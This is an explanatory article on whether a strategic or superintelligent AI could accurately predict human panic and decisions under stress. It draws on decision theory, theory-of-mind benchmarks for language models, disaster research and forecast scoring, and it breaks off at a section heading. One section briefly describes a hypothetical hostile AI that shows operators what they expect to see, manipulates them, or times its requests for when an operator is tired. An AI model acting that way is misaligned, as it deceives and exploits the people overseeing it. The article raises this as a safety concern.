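# Would a strategic or superintelligent AI predict human panic and irrationality accurately?

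## What the question asks

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans around people needs a model of how they decide, either built in or learned. Economists and psychologists have long built such models, most of which fit best when people are calm, informed and in no hurry. But people also make choices when they are frightened, rushed or confused. Panic is the extreme case. In the strict sense, it means fearful flight or action that disregards available information and other people, so fear, haste or a rush for the exit does not by itself count as panic.

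In an invented example, smoke fills an office. An emergency exit with a lit sign is a few steps from the desks, and the door everyone came in through that morning is at the far end of the floor. An ideal reasoner would take the near exit, but 70 percent of the people take the far door.

The example doesn't require anyone in this office to be panicking. One person may walk calmly to the far door because it is the way she knows, and hold it open for a colleague. Another may run there without seeing the sign. The 70 percent is an assumption of the example, and only studies of real fires can establish how people behave in them.

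### Ideal and bounded reasoners

An ideal reasoner is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility given its beliefs, at no cost in time or effort. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

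Suppose each minute in the smoke lowers utility by one unit. The far door always opens and takes three minutes to reach, so its expected utility is −3. The near exit takes half a minute but has a one-in-ten chance of not opening, and a person who fails to open it and then crosses to the far door spends five and a half minutes in the smoke. Its expected utility is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−5.5) = −1. The near exit is better by 2 units.

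The words "given its beliefs" mean that a choice can be rational even if it rests on a mistaken belief. On the same figures, a person who thinks the near exit is more likely than not to be stuck should take the far door, even if she is wrong about the exit. Walking to the far door therefore doesn't prove that someone is irrational, and explaining the 70 percent requires knowing what those people believed.

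John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the formula its modern foundation in 1944. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an agent whose preferences meet three conditions will choose as if it were maximising a sum of this kind. One condition is that the agent can rank any two options and never ranks options in a circle. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* opens by distinguishing theories of how people should decide from theories of how they do. This theory is of the first kind, though classical economists often used it as the second. It fails as a description of how people decide, and a review by Ho and Griffiths (2021), *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, traces the evidence to the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists began to document how people's choices violate the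 conditions.

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by time, attention, memory and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that has the information and computing capacity of a real organism. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with perfect rationality using a bet on a remote digit of π. Under the pure theory, the bettor must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The problem is urgent in smoke, because a person who stood still to work out the sum above would use up the minutes being calculated. Leaving the way one came in, without thinking, can be a sensible rule for a mind with limits, though it may still be the wrong one in this office.

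### Forward prediction and inverse inference

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Forward prediction is reasoning from what someone believes and wants to what they will do. If someone wants to get out and thinks the near exit works, we would predict that they will take it. Inverse inference is reasoning from what someone did to what they believe or want. If they went to the far door, perhaps they think the near one is stuck.

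Forward prediction needs a rule that links beliefs and wants to actions. "People always take the best option" is one such rule, and it is plainly too strict. The usual replacement is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice, in which a person chooses better options more often but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, U(a) is the utility (or expected utility) of that option, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each option is its value of exp(β × U) divided by the total for all options. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With a utility difference of 2, as between the two exits, and a beta of 1, the odds in favour of the better option are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the person chooses it 88 percent of the time. At a beta of 0.5 that falls to 73 percent, and at a beta of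 2 it rises to 98 percent. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the choice is completely random when beta is zero, and the person becomes an ideal reasoner as beta grows towards infinity.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula with a proof. A modeller who assumes only that a person settles for a result somewhat below the best available will arrive at this formula, with a lower beta the more the person is willing to give up. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the formula the most popular model with a random element in reward inference, the branch of AI research that tries to recover what people want from what they do. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the formula is still the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on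 people's choices between pairs of its answers.

The formula fails in the example of the two exits. With a beta of 1, it predicts that 88 percent of the office will use the near exit, but only 30 percent do. No other non-negative beta can fix this, because the formula always gives the better option at least an even chance. A modeller could add a utility for familiarity, but would have to know in advance that familiarity matters. A low beta describes people who choose at random, whereas the people in the office tend to choose the same exit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a different model because human error is often systematic in this way.

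Inverse inference runs the same rule backwards. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* that researchers typically assume an observer has a noisily rational model of other people and inverts it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a worker is sure the near exit is stuck, and an 80 percent chance that she holds the one-in-ten estimate used above. With a beta of 1, she would take the far door 92 percent of the time in the first case and 12 percent in the second. When the observer sees her take it, his probability that she is sure the exit is stuck rises from 20 to 66 percent. An observer who assumed she was an ideal reasoner would have become certain of it, and he would have been wrong if she had taken the far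 door only because she came in that way.

### Strategic AI and superintelligence

The answer may depend on how capable the AI is. A strategic AI chooses its actions partly by anticipating how others will respond. It need not exceed human ability. For example, a program that haggles over a price is strategic if it considers how the seller is likely to reply when choosing its offer, even if its prediction is wrong.

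A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *Advanced agent properties*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a stricter definition, on which a superintelligence outperforms every human on every cognitive problem. If predicting frightened people is a cognitive problem, such a system is by definition better at it than any human. It could still often be wrong if human forecasters are poor or if the behaviour is hard for anyone to foresee. A stronger claim is that the system is epistemically efficient, meaning that its estimates have no bias a human could predict in advance. That claim needs a separate argument.

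Predicting human irrationality as well as people do is a modest standard. Liu and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overestimate how rational others are. A strategic AI that matched human judgment might therefore make the same mistake and expect most people evacuating an office to use the nearest exit.

An AI's abilities can also be uneven. Arbital lists realistic modelling of human psychology as a separate threshold from general superintelligence, and calls a system with reduced capability in this area a "behaviorist AI". A system could thus be brilliant at engineering and poor at reading people, or the reverse. One commenter on the page objects that discussions of AI safety switch between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The objection is fair here, because an argument about what a superintelligence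 must get right has little bearing on a system that falls short of one.

### Knowing, predicting and acting

The claim that a capable AI "would understand human panic" can mean that the system knows that people panic, that it predicts what they will do, or that it acts well on the prediction. Suppose an AI system runs the office building. It knows that people panic and tend to follow habits if it can explain this correctly when asked. It predicts what they will do if, before the smoke comes, it expects about 70 percent of them to go to the far door. It acts well if it then clears the corridor behind that door, or makes the near exit so obvious that fewer people pass it by. Experiments on language models show that a system can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

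*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can tell what a person knows can also predict what that person will do, using 1,147 very short stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked each model whether Mary was aware of the mould and whether she would pay or report it. They then told the model that she had paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 98.5 percent on what the characters knew, 64.4 percent on what they would do and 40.0 percent on whether the act was reasonable. The older o1-preview had the best score on behaviour, 84.1 percent.

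The models had the relevant knowledge but often failed to use it. When the researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its score on predicting behaviour rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent. Newer models may not need the reminder. But nobody in these stories is frightened or in a hurry, and predicting what people will do in the smoke-filled office also requires some understanding of how fear and haste affect choices.

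*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the ability to predict others, which it calls "literal" theory of mind, from the ability to adapt to them, which it calls "functional" theory of mind. In its rock-paper-scissors experiment, language models played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. LLAMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the move correctly 96.8 percent of the time, but scored an average of 0.971 points per round below the best possible play, where a win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Random play would score 1 point per round below the best, while making the best reply to the model's own predictions would score 0.048 below.

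A model can also act well while predicting poorly. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason step by step before answering, played almost perfectly against the same kind of opponent, losing just 0.074 points per round. But it predicted the opponent's moves correctly only 63.7 percent of the time. Similarly, a building manager can help everyone in the office by keeping both routes clear and lit, without predicting which one they will take.

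Both sets of results come from small tests, and Riemer and colleagues worked mainly with open models that are now old. Newer work still makes the distinction. *DialToM* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, has separate tasks for inferring a speaker's state and for forecasting where the conversation will go. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, in their October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat the "knowing-doing gap" as an open problem for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. They report that many researchers expect memory and tools to narrow the gap, but that direct evidence is scarce and mixed.

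### Why the answer matters

A system meant to help people will give them the wrong help if its model of them is wrong. If the building system expects ideal reasoners, it will send the fire crew to the near exit and leave the far corridor to fill up. An accurate model matters as much when a system infers people's values from their behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that systems need to interpret behaviour to learn what individuals value, and a system that treats every hasty choice as considered will learn values that the person does not hold.

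A system working against people could use the same skill to exploit them. Arbital describes an AI that can guess what its human operators expect to see and arrange to show it to them, or that manipulates them outright. Such a system could wait to make its request until an operator was tired and under a deadline. Its task would also be easier in one respect, because it may need only one person to make a mistake, while the building system has to get everybody out. Riemer and colleagues expect people to welcome an AI that adapts to them when the relationship is mostly collaborative and to fear exploitation when it is mostly adversarial. This is part of why they want researchers to measure how well an AI can adapt to people.

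Poor prediction would also hamper a hostile system. A system that expected its operator to weigh the evidence first would have no plan for what to do if she panicked and shut it down for no reason she could defend.

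## How people behave in danger and under pressure

Sociologists who study disasters have looked for people who panic for decades and found few. Far more often, people were slow to leave, asked each other what was going on and stopped to help. Films and news reports are full of people who panic in a crisis, which makes it easy to picture an operator who panics and shuts down a system for no good reason. An AI that expected mass panic would be wrong about most emergencies, and so would one that expected everybody to head for the exit at the first sign of smoke.

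### The popular image and the disaster research

In *Panic*, the sociologist Clarke (2002) argues that terror is common in disasters but that reckless or selfish flight is rare. He illustrates the popular image of panic with disaster films in which people climb over friends, family and strangers to save themselves. He cites the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German and Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War and found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that he could cite only a very few marginal cases of panic from its nearly 700 field studies. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to quantify how rare panic is.

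One of Clarke's cases is the May 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff told them to leave. A handful went to the front entrance, met smoke and fire, and came back. The rest filed calmly towards two side exits. When the smoke and flames reached the room, some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables. All the deaths happened near the side exits, but he thinks that panic probably caused none of them, and that more people would have lived if the crowd had felt urgency sooner.

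Survivors often use the word "panic", but Clarke concludes that they are usually reporting fear. In June 1999 an American Airlines jet ran off the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, and caught fire, and 11 of the 145 people aboard died. One survivor told investigators that "panic set in", then described how he and several other men had tried to widen a hole in the fuselage, and how he had let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him. Anyone who counted how often the word appears in testimony would therefore overestimate how often people panic.

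Clarke argues that people in a disaster help those next to them because the rules of ordinary life still apply. Psychologists have proposed shared identity as a further cause. In *Everyone for themselves*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of mass emergencies and compared those who had identified strongly with the crowd with those who had not. They tested whether a shared identity increases solidarity, and whether the emergency itself can create one. The University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation (ESRC project)*, the research group's own summary, reports that a shared identity does increase solidarity and that an emergency can create one. Among football fans, for example, the sense of unity spread to everyone in danger, whichever team they supported.

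The same researchers gathered accounts from over 90 survivors of the London bombings of July 2005. They found no mass panic and little selfishness, according to Field's *Study reveals crowd co-operation during 7/7 bombings* (2009). In *Cooperation versus competition in a mass emergency evacuation*, Drury, Cocking and colleagues had participants escape from a burning underground station in virtual reality. They found that the shared threat strengthened participants' identification with the crowd.

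This evidence has weaknesses. BPS Research Digest's *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (2009) reports the researchers' caution that survivors who were less willing to talk might have told a different story, and that some of the events had happened more than two decades earlier. People who pushed past others have a reason to decline an interview. Virtual reality experiments don't rely on old memories, but their participants are not in real danger.

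Disaster researchers also report that people tend to leave by routes they know. The psychologist Jonathan Sime (1985) studied the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man and found that people moved towards familiar places and familiar people. People in the invented office with the two exits follow this pattern. But instructions can override this tendency. At the Supper Club, most people used the side exits once staff had told them to go.

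### The World Trade Center evacuation

The most detailed figures come from the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), the official study of the evacuation, drew on telephone interviews with 803 survivors picked at random from lists of badge holders, more than 200 face-to-face interviews, and records of emergency calls. It estimates that about 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first aircraft struck at 8:46 a.m. About 87 percent of them got out, including more than 99 percent of those below the floors that the aircraft hit.

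Most of the north tower's survivors did not leave at once. Half had left their floor within three minutes, but on floors 77 to 91, just below the impact, it took five minutes for half to leave. The most common answer was one minute or less, but the averages ranged from 4.8 to 7.4 minutes in different parts of the tower because a few people took more than half an hour. The survey also covered what people did before leaving.

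| Activity before leaving the floor (Averill and colleagues) | North tower | South tower |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered personal items | 46% | 57% |
| Helped others | 30% | 34% |
| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Talked on the telephone | 16% | 16% |
| Shut down computers | 6% | 7% |
| Fought fire or smoke | 6% | 1% |
| Continued working | 3% | 6% |

One person on a floor in the 90s of the World Trade Center stopped a colleague's bleeding, then collected a briefcase, a fire extinguisher and four diet sodas before heading for the stairs. Another, on a floor in the 60s, went back to the fax machine because some documents had not gone through. Averill and colleagues attribute more than 100 deaths below the north tower's impact floors to delayed or interrupted evacuation.

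To explain the delays, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the interviews. People who saw smoke, damage or other signs of danger tended to take longer to leave, because they looked for information, which led them to spend time preparing. Starting on a higher floor also made people more likely to seek information and prepare, which slowed them down, but apart from that it made them leave sooner. How much danger people felt they were in had no direct effect on when they left.

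A predictor with a simple rule, such as "the worse the signs, the faster people go", would have got this wrong. A better rule would still have missed some cases. The model accounted for 49 percent of the variation in delay in the north tower and 56 percent in the south, figures that Averill and colleagues call extraordinarily high for a study of evacuation. But the model was fitted after the event, using evacuees' own answers, and a system forecasting beforehand would have had less to go on.

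At about 9:00 a.m., with the north tower burning, an announcement told people in the south tower to return to their offices. About two minutes later, another said they could begin to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it, and within a minute the second aircraft hit. By then, about 75 percent of those who had started above the 78th floor, the lowest the aircraft struck, were already below it. The researchers estimate that leaving without orders, together with using the lifts, saved roughly 3,000 lives in that tower. A model that assumed people simply obey officials would not have predicted these early departures.

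About two-thirds of the survivors said they took the closest staircase, so in this choice they looked much like ideal reasoners. But just over half of the occupants had never used a stairwell in the towers before that day, so many had no familiar staircase to choose. The finding therefore doesn't refute the research on familiar routes.

The survey could reach only survivors. Averill and colleagues warn that this distorts the figures for the upper floors of the south tower, where most of those who waited died. They also report that solidarity was not universal, since colleagues left behind some people who had trouble walking, though strangers later helped them down.

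### Crushes and crowd models

Clarke argues that "panic" is often a poor explanation even when people have died in a crush, though he accepts that football stampedes and uncontrolled flight do occur. In December 1979, about 8,000 people waited outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. When the doors opened, about 25 people fell and 11 died. Those nearby formed a human cordon to protect the fallen, but people further back could not see what was happening and kept pushing. In Ghana in 2001, 130 people died at a football ground with locked exits after police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000.

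The 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island is harder to reconcile with the reassuring account of how people behave in danger. People began to leave within about half a minute, with the flames visible on the stage. Federal investigators found that around two-thirds of them headed for the main entrance, where a crush soon blocked the way out, and 100 people died. Leaving early by the nearest known door is reasonable for one person but can be disastrous when several hundred do it together. To predict such an outcome, an AI would have to consider the crush as much as the motives of the people in it.

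Dirk Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek (2000) built the best-known model of such a crush. They treated each person as a body that obeys an equation of motion:

m × dv/dt = m × (v* − v)/τ + forces from other people + forces from walls

Here m is the person's mass, v is their velocity, v* is the velocity they want, and τ is the time they take to adjust. The forces from other people keep bodies apart and, once they touch, add compression and friction. The model represents panic mainly as a higher desired speed. In a simulation of 200 people leaving a room through a door one metre wide, the crowd got out faster as the desired speed rose to about 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. Above that, bodies jammed in an arch around the door and the room took longer to empty. The researchers called this "faster is slower". In another simulation, of a smoke-filled room, people escaped best when they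 partly searched for themselves and partly followed others.

The model assumes that frightened people speed up, push and copy one another, which is much of what disaster researchers dispute. It leaves out people who go back for a colleague, stop to telephone home or spend five minutes deciding whether the alarm is real. Jamming at the door also depends on pushing, whatever the cause. When Milad Haghani and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers to hurry out of a room without shoving, hurrying got them out sooner. A crowd eager to see a band can jam a door as well as a terrified one can, so the model is useful for predicting what happens once people press together, but much less useful for predicting whether they will do so.

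### What acute stress does to decisions

Acute stress, the short-term bodily and mental response to threat or urgent demand, can change how a person decides without making them panic. One effect is narrowed attention. Gershon Weltman and colleagues (1971) shut volunteers in a pressure chamber and told them the pressure was rising as it would on a dive, although it never changed. The volunteers did as well as a control group at a task in front of them but missed more of the lights that came on at the edge of their vision. People under stress can miss a lit exit sign in the same way.

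Stress can also make people fall back on habit. In an experiment by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf (2009), some participants held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and filmed them, and the others held a hand in warm water. All of them then learned that one choice on a computer usually led to one food and a different choice to another. Next, each participant ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. Anyone choosing based on the outcome should then have avoided the option that led to that food. The unstressed participants did, but the stressed ones kept choosing it about as often as before.

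In that experiment, stress came before the learning, whereas most people learn the way out of their office long before any fire. Schwabe and Wolf (2010) therefore stressed people after the learning, and again found that stress favoured habit. This may explain why the office workers take the far door, although a preference for a snack learned in an hour is very different from a route walked every morning. Tom Smeets and colleagues (2019) later found that the shift to habit depended on how strongly a person's body released the stress hormone cortisol. The same alarm may therefore make one worker fall back on habit without affecting her neighbour's choices.

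In laboratory experiments, stress has a small average effect on decisions. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) pooled 32 datasets, with 1,829 participants, on decisions under uncertainty after stress. Stressed participants took more risks, sought rewards more and decided somewhat worse. The overall difference was 0.17 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen stressed person would make riskier or worse decisions than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 55 percent of the time. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where risk-taking was a disadvantage and close to zero in the others.

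People can respond to stress very differently even when the average effect is small. Nichole Lighthall and colleagues (2009) found that stress made men take more risks and women take fewer in a game where players pump up a balloon for money. But Starcke and Brand found no significant effect of gender or age when they pooled the studies, so a predictor should not adjust much for either. Researchers cannot ethically frighten people the way a fire does, and the effects of real danger may be larger or of a different kind.

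Time pressure may not affect choices in the same direction as other kinds of stress. Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles. Those with the least time made safer choices and spent more of that time looking at what they could lose. An AI predicting behavior would therefore need to track whether people are rushed separately from whether they are frightened, because a single measure of "irrationality" would miss the difference.

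### When running is rational

Behaviour that looks like panic is sometimes a person's best choice, given what she expects others to do. The Fire Adapted Network, which works with communities at risk of wildfire, notes that a response can look like panic to outside observers when it is rational from the threatened person's point of view. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig (1983) showed how this can happen at a bank, and a small example loosely based on their model makes the reasoning exact.

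A bank takes 100 dollars from each of 100 depositors and lends out all 10,000. If the loans run for a year, they pay back 150 dollars for every 100. If the bank calls them in early, it recovers only what it lent. The bank promises 110 dollars to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end of the year among those who waited.

In a normal year 20 depositors need their money early. They take out 2,200 dollars, the remaining 7,800 grows to 11,700, and the other 80 depositors get about 146 dollars each. Anyone who doesn't need their money early does better by waiting.

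Now suppose a depositor expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can pay 90 people in full and give the next one 100 dollars before it runs out of money. If she waits, she gets nothing, but if she joins the queue at a random place, she gets 100 dollars on average. So she should withdraw too, and so should everyone who shares her expectation, even though the bank's loans are sound and a run would leave them all worse off.

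The point at which she should change her mind follows from the same figures. If n other people withdraw and she waits, she receives

1.5 × (10,000 − 110n) / (100 − n)

dollars. With 72 others withdrawing, that comes to about 111, and she should wait. With 73 it is about 109, and she should take the 110. One more person in the queue is enough to reverse the right decision.

Bank runs are hard to predict even for a system that knows the bank's accounts perfectly, because the accounts can be the same in a calm year and in a run, with only the depositors' beliefs about each other changing. A rumour that nobody believes can still start a run if each depositor thinks others might believe it. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day in March 2023. Most of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason not to be last. Depositors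 who run because they expect others to are not panicking in the strict sense, since they are paying close attention to their information and to what other people are doing. The same logic can apply at a crowded exit, where someone who is sure that others will push gains little by standing back.

### Mispredicting fear

People in a calm, "cold" state also predict their own behaviour under pressure badly, because they underestimate how much fear, pain or hunger will change what they want. Once they are in a "hot" state, they underestimate how much the feeling is influencing them. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot-cold empathy gap. Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked women about pain relief before, during and after childbirth. About a month beforehand they preferred to avoid anaesthesia, but their preference shifted towards it during active labour and had shifted back a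 month after the birth.

The gap also affects predictions about other people, because people use their own state as a guide. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. An office worker who says in a survey that she would go straight to the nearest exit in an emergency is also guessing from her current state. She is calm when she answers, so even a sincere answer may be poor evidence of what she would do.

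Officials make a different mistake when they withhold information because they expect the public to panic. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives did not tell the public or even government officials how serious it was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". He also describes the US Army's destruction of its chemical weapons. The Army had said that none of the chemicals could escape. After some did, it assured people that there had been no danger, and researchers found that many did not trust its promises. These people might then ignore a true warning about a serious leak.

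People need a reason to hurry, as they did at the Supper Club, so withholding information can delay an evacuation by minutes. Proulx and Sime (1991) compared evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle, England. Passengers were slow to react when only an alarm bell rang. They left much faster when staff or loudspeakers told them what was wrong and where to go.

Clarke and Chess (2008) go further in *Elites and Panic*, arguing that elites can cause panic and can panic themselves. They draw partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, and describe the argument as "evocative, not definitive". Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, suggests why the belief that the public panics survives among organisations that have seen little of the research. If the public is fragile, experts should plan for crises, so the belief suits defence, intelligence and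 technology bodies that want a larger role in that planning. This explains why an organisation might welcome the belief, but not whether its officials sincerely hold it.

Officials are sometimes right to worry about how people will react to an announcement. Before 2000, when many people feared widespread computer failures, the chair of the Federal Reserve worried that the public would rush to withdraw cash. That concern was reasonable because, as the bank example shows, a warning that others may empty a bank gives each depositor a reason to help empty it, unlike a fire warning, which gives people a reason to do what will save them. A human or machine adviser would need to know which kind of warning it was dealing with before recommending silence.

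### What a system learns from text

Language models learn about emergencies from what people have written. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, is trained on the plots of disaster films, headlines about stampedes and accounts by survivors who say "panic" when they mean fear. The Fire Adapted Network points out that drama attracts coverage, and a sentence about people fleeing down a road is shorter and more exciting than one about residents choosing a sensible route. Most of this writing also comes from people who were calm when they wrote it, so the training data may reflect the hot-cold empathy gap. Records made during an emergency, such as the calls that Averill and colleagues studied, are a small exception.

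Research papers can also repeat the popular image of people as irrational in disasters. In *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026) use language models to simulate evacuees. They call behaviour in disasters "irrational, heterogeneous, and difficult to predict", and list panic among the influences on it. They cite delays, gathering belongings and helping neighbours as evidence that people rarely behave as rational agents. Survivors of the towers reported similar behaviour, but calling it irrational is more doubtful, since helping a neighbour is rational for somebody who cares what happens to the neighbour.

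The same training data also contain Clarke's article and the official study of the towers, so a model may well have learned both accounts. It might correctly answer that people rarely panic in fires if asked directly. But it might still describe a screaming crowd at the door if asked to predict what 200 office workers will do when the alarm sounds, even though many of them would be looking for their coats.

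## What it means to predict a person accurately

Disaster research describes how people usually behave, but a forecast has to be about something more specific. In the office fire, a system could predict one person's act, such as whether a particular accountant takes the far door. It could also predict the share of the staff who take that door, or the outcome when everyone's choices interact, such as whether the corridor behind the door jams. A system can be good at one of these predictions and poor at another.

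Groups are often easier to predict than their members. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shop that cuts a price. A model might predict very well that sales will rise by 5 percent but be unable to predict which customers will buy more. If each of 100 office workers independently has a 70 percent chance of taking the far door, between 61 and 79 of them will take it about 95 percent of the time, though nobody can say in advance which ones.

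That calculation fails if people copy each other. Suppose everyone follows whoever moves first, and that person has a 70 percent chance of choosing the far door. Each worker's chance is still 70 percent, but either all 100 workers go there or none do. A forecaster who had every individual probability right could still be badly wrong about how many workers use that door.

The kind of prediction a system needs depends on its purpose. A system that manages a building mostly needs to predict the distribution of behavior across the group and the overall outcome. A system whose goal is to get one tired operator to approve a request needs to predict that operator's behavior, which is usually harder.

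### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance should happen. A single fire can't show whether she is calibrated, because if she gives a worker a 70 percent chance of taking the far door, her forecast is consistent with the worker taking it or not.

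Logarithmic loss gives each forecast a score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a lower score is better. If she gives the far door a probability of q and 70 percent of people take it, her expected loss per person is

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The table compares four forecasts. The noisily rational one uses a beta of 1, as in the original example.

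| Forecast for the far door | Loss if the person takes the far door | Loss if the person takes the near exit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (the true share) | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 (a coin flip) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.12 (noisily rational) | 2.12 | 0.13 | 1.52 |
| 0.01 (idealising) | 4.61 | 0.01 | 3.23 |

The expected loss is lowest when q equals the true share, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. Compared with a coin flip, knowing the true share lowers the expected loss by only 0.08, while being nearly certain that people will behave ideally raises it by more than 2.5. A forecaster who knew nothing about fires and gave even odds would therefore do far better than one who trusted the theory of ideal choice. The idealising forecaster in the table leaves a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If she had left none, her loss would have been infinite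 as soon as one person took the far door.

Even the best of these forecasts is often wrong about individuals. A forecaster who has to name a door for each worker should always name the far one, and will be wrong for 30 percent of them. Better reasoning from the same facts can't reduce that figure, but more facts might. Suppose half the staff once used the near exit in a drill, and 50 percent of that half take the far door in the fire, compared with 90 percent of the rest. A forecaster who knows which workers used the near exit in the drill can say 0.50 for them and 0.90 for the others, which lowers her expected loss to 0.51. She and a colleague who says 0.70 for everybody are both perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful. Calibration alone is therefore a weak test of whether an AI understands people.

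### How much is left to predict

A loss of 0.61 could mean that the forecaster is poor or that the behaviour is hard to foresee. Fudenberg and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_irreducible)

E_naive is the error of a crude rule such as guessing at random, E_model is the error of the model, and E_irreducible is the lowest error any model could reach using the same information. A completeness of 0 means the model does no better than the crude rule, and a completeness of 1 means its error is as low as E_irreducible.

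Someone who knows only the overall share in the office can do no better than to forecast 0.70 for everybody, so that forecast is 100 percent complete. Once the drill records are available, the lowest possible loss drops to 0.51, and the same forecast is only 45 percent complete. If the exits' utilities are the noisily rational model's only input, its best fit is a beta of zero, which is a coin flip, so it is zero percent complete with either set of facts.

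To estimate the irreducible error in real data, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts whatever people usually did in each situation in the experiment. In one test, 179 Swiss students stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that students would state each lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory, which allows for people weighing losses and gains differently and distorting probabilities, reduced this to 68.43. The lookup table's error was 65.58, so prospect theory achieved 92 percent of the possible reduction in error.

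They also tested a level-k model, which assumes that players think only a few steps ahead about each other, on unfamiliar games with three possible moves. In games where one move was clearly best against an opponent who chose at random, the model was wrong 28 percent of the time and the lookup table 27 percent. In games where no move was always worse than another, the model was wrong 49 percent of the time and the lookup table 41 percent. How predictable people are depends heavily on the choice in front of them, so a single accuracy figure for "predicting humans" would mean little.

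Prediction error is "irreducible" only with the information at hand. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and then predicted their answers to the others. The lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. A system with data on a handful of someone's choices can therefore predict that person's other choices better than a system with data only on the average person.

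Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories* that a high completeness score can be misleading, because a very flexible model will be complete on almost any data. They generated 2,000 random patterns of behaviour and checked how closely each theory could imitate them. Prospect theory came about four times as close as the naive rule did, so its good fit to real people is less impressive than it seems. A simple model of play in games barely beat the naive rule on the random patterns, so its good fit to real players is better evidence that it describes something true about them.

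Both scores also rate a model at its best-fitting parameter values, which researchers find after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that lowers a theory's score if many of its possible parameter values fit badly. This version is closer to the building system's situation, because the system has to choose a beta before the smoke appears.

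Nobody can build a good lookup table for a fire, because no two fires expose the same people to the same conditions. The lottery experiment had about 179 answers for each lottery, and the games had about 50 plays each. Without repeated observations like these, the lowest achievable error in an emergency is unknown. When an AI predicts evacuees' behavior poorly, it will be hard to tell whether a better AI could have predicted it more accurately.

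### The Fragile Families Challenge

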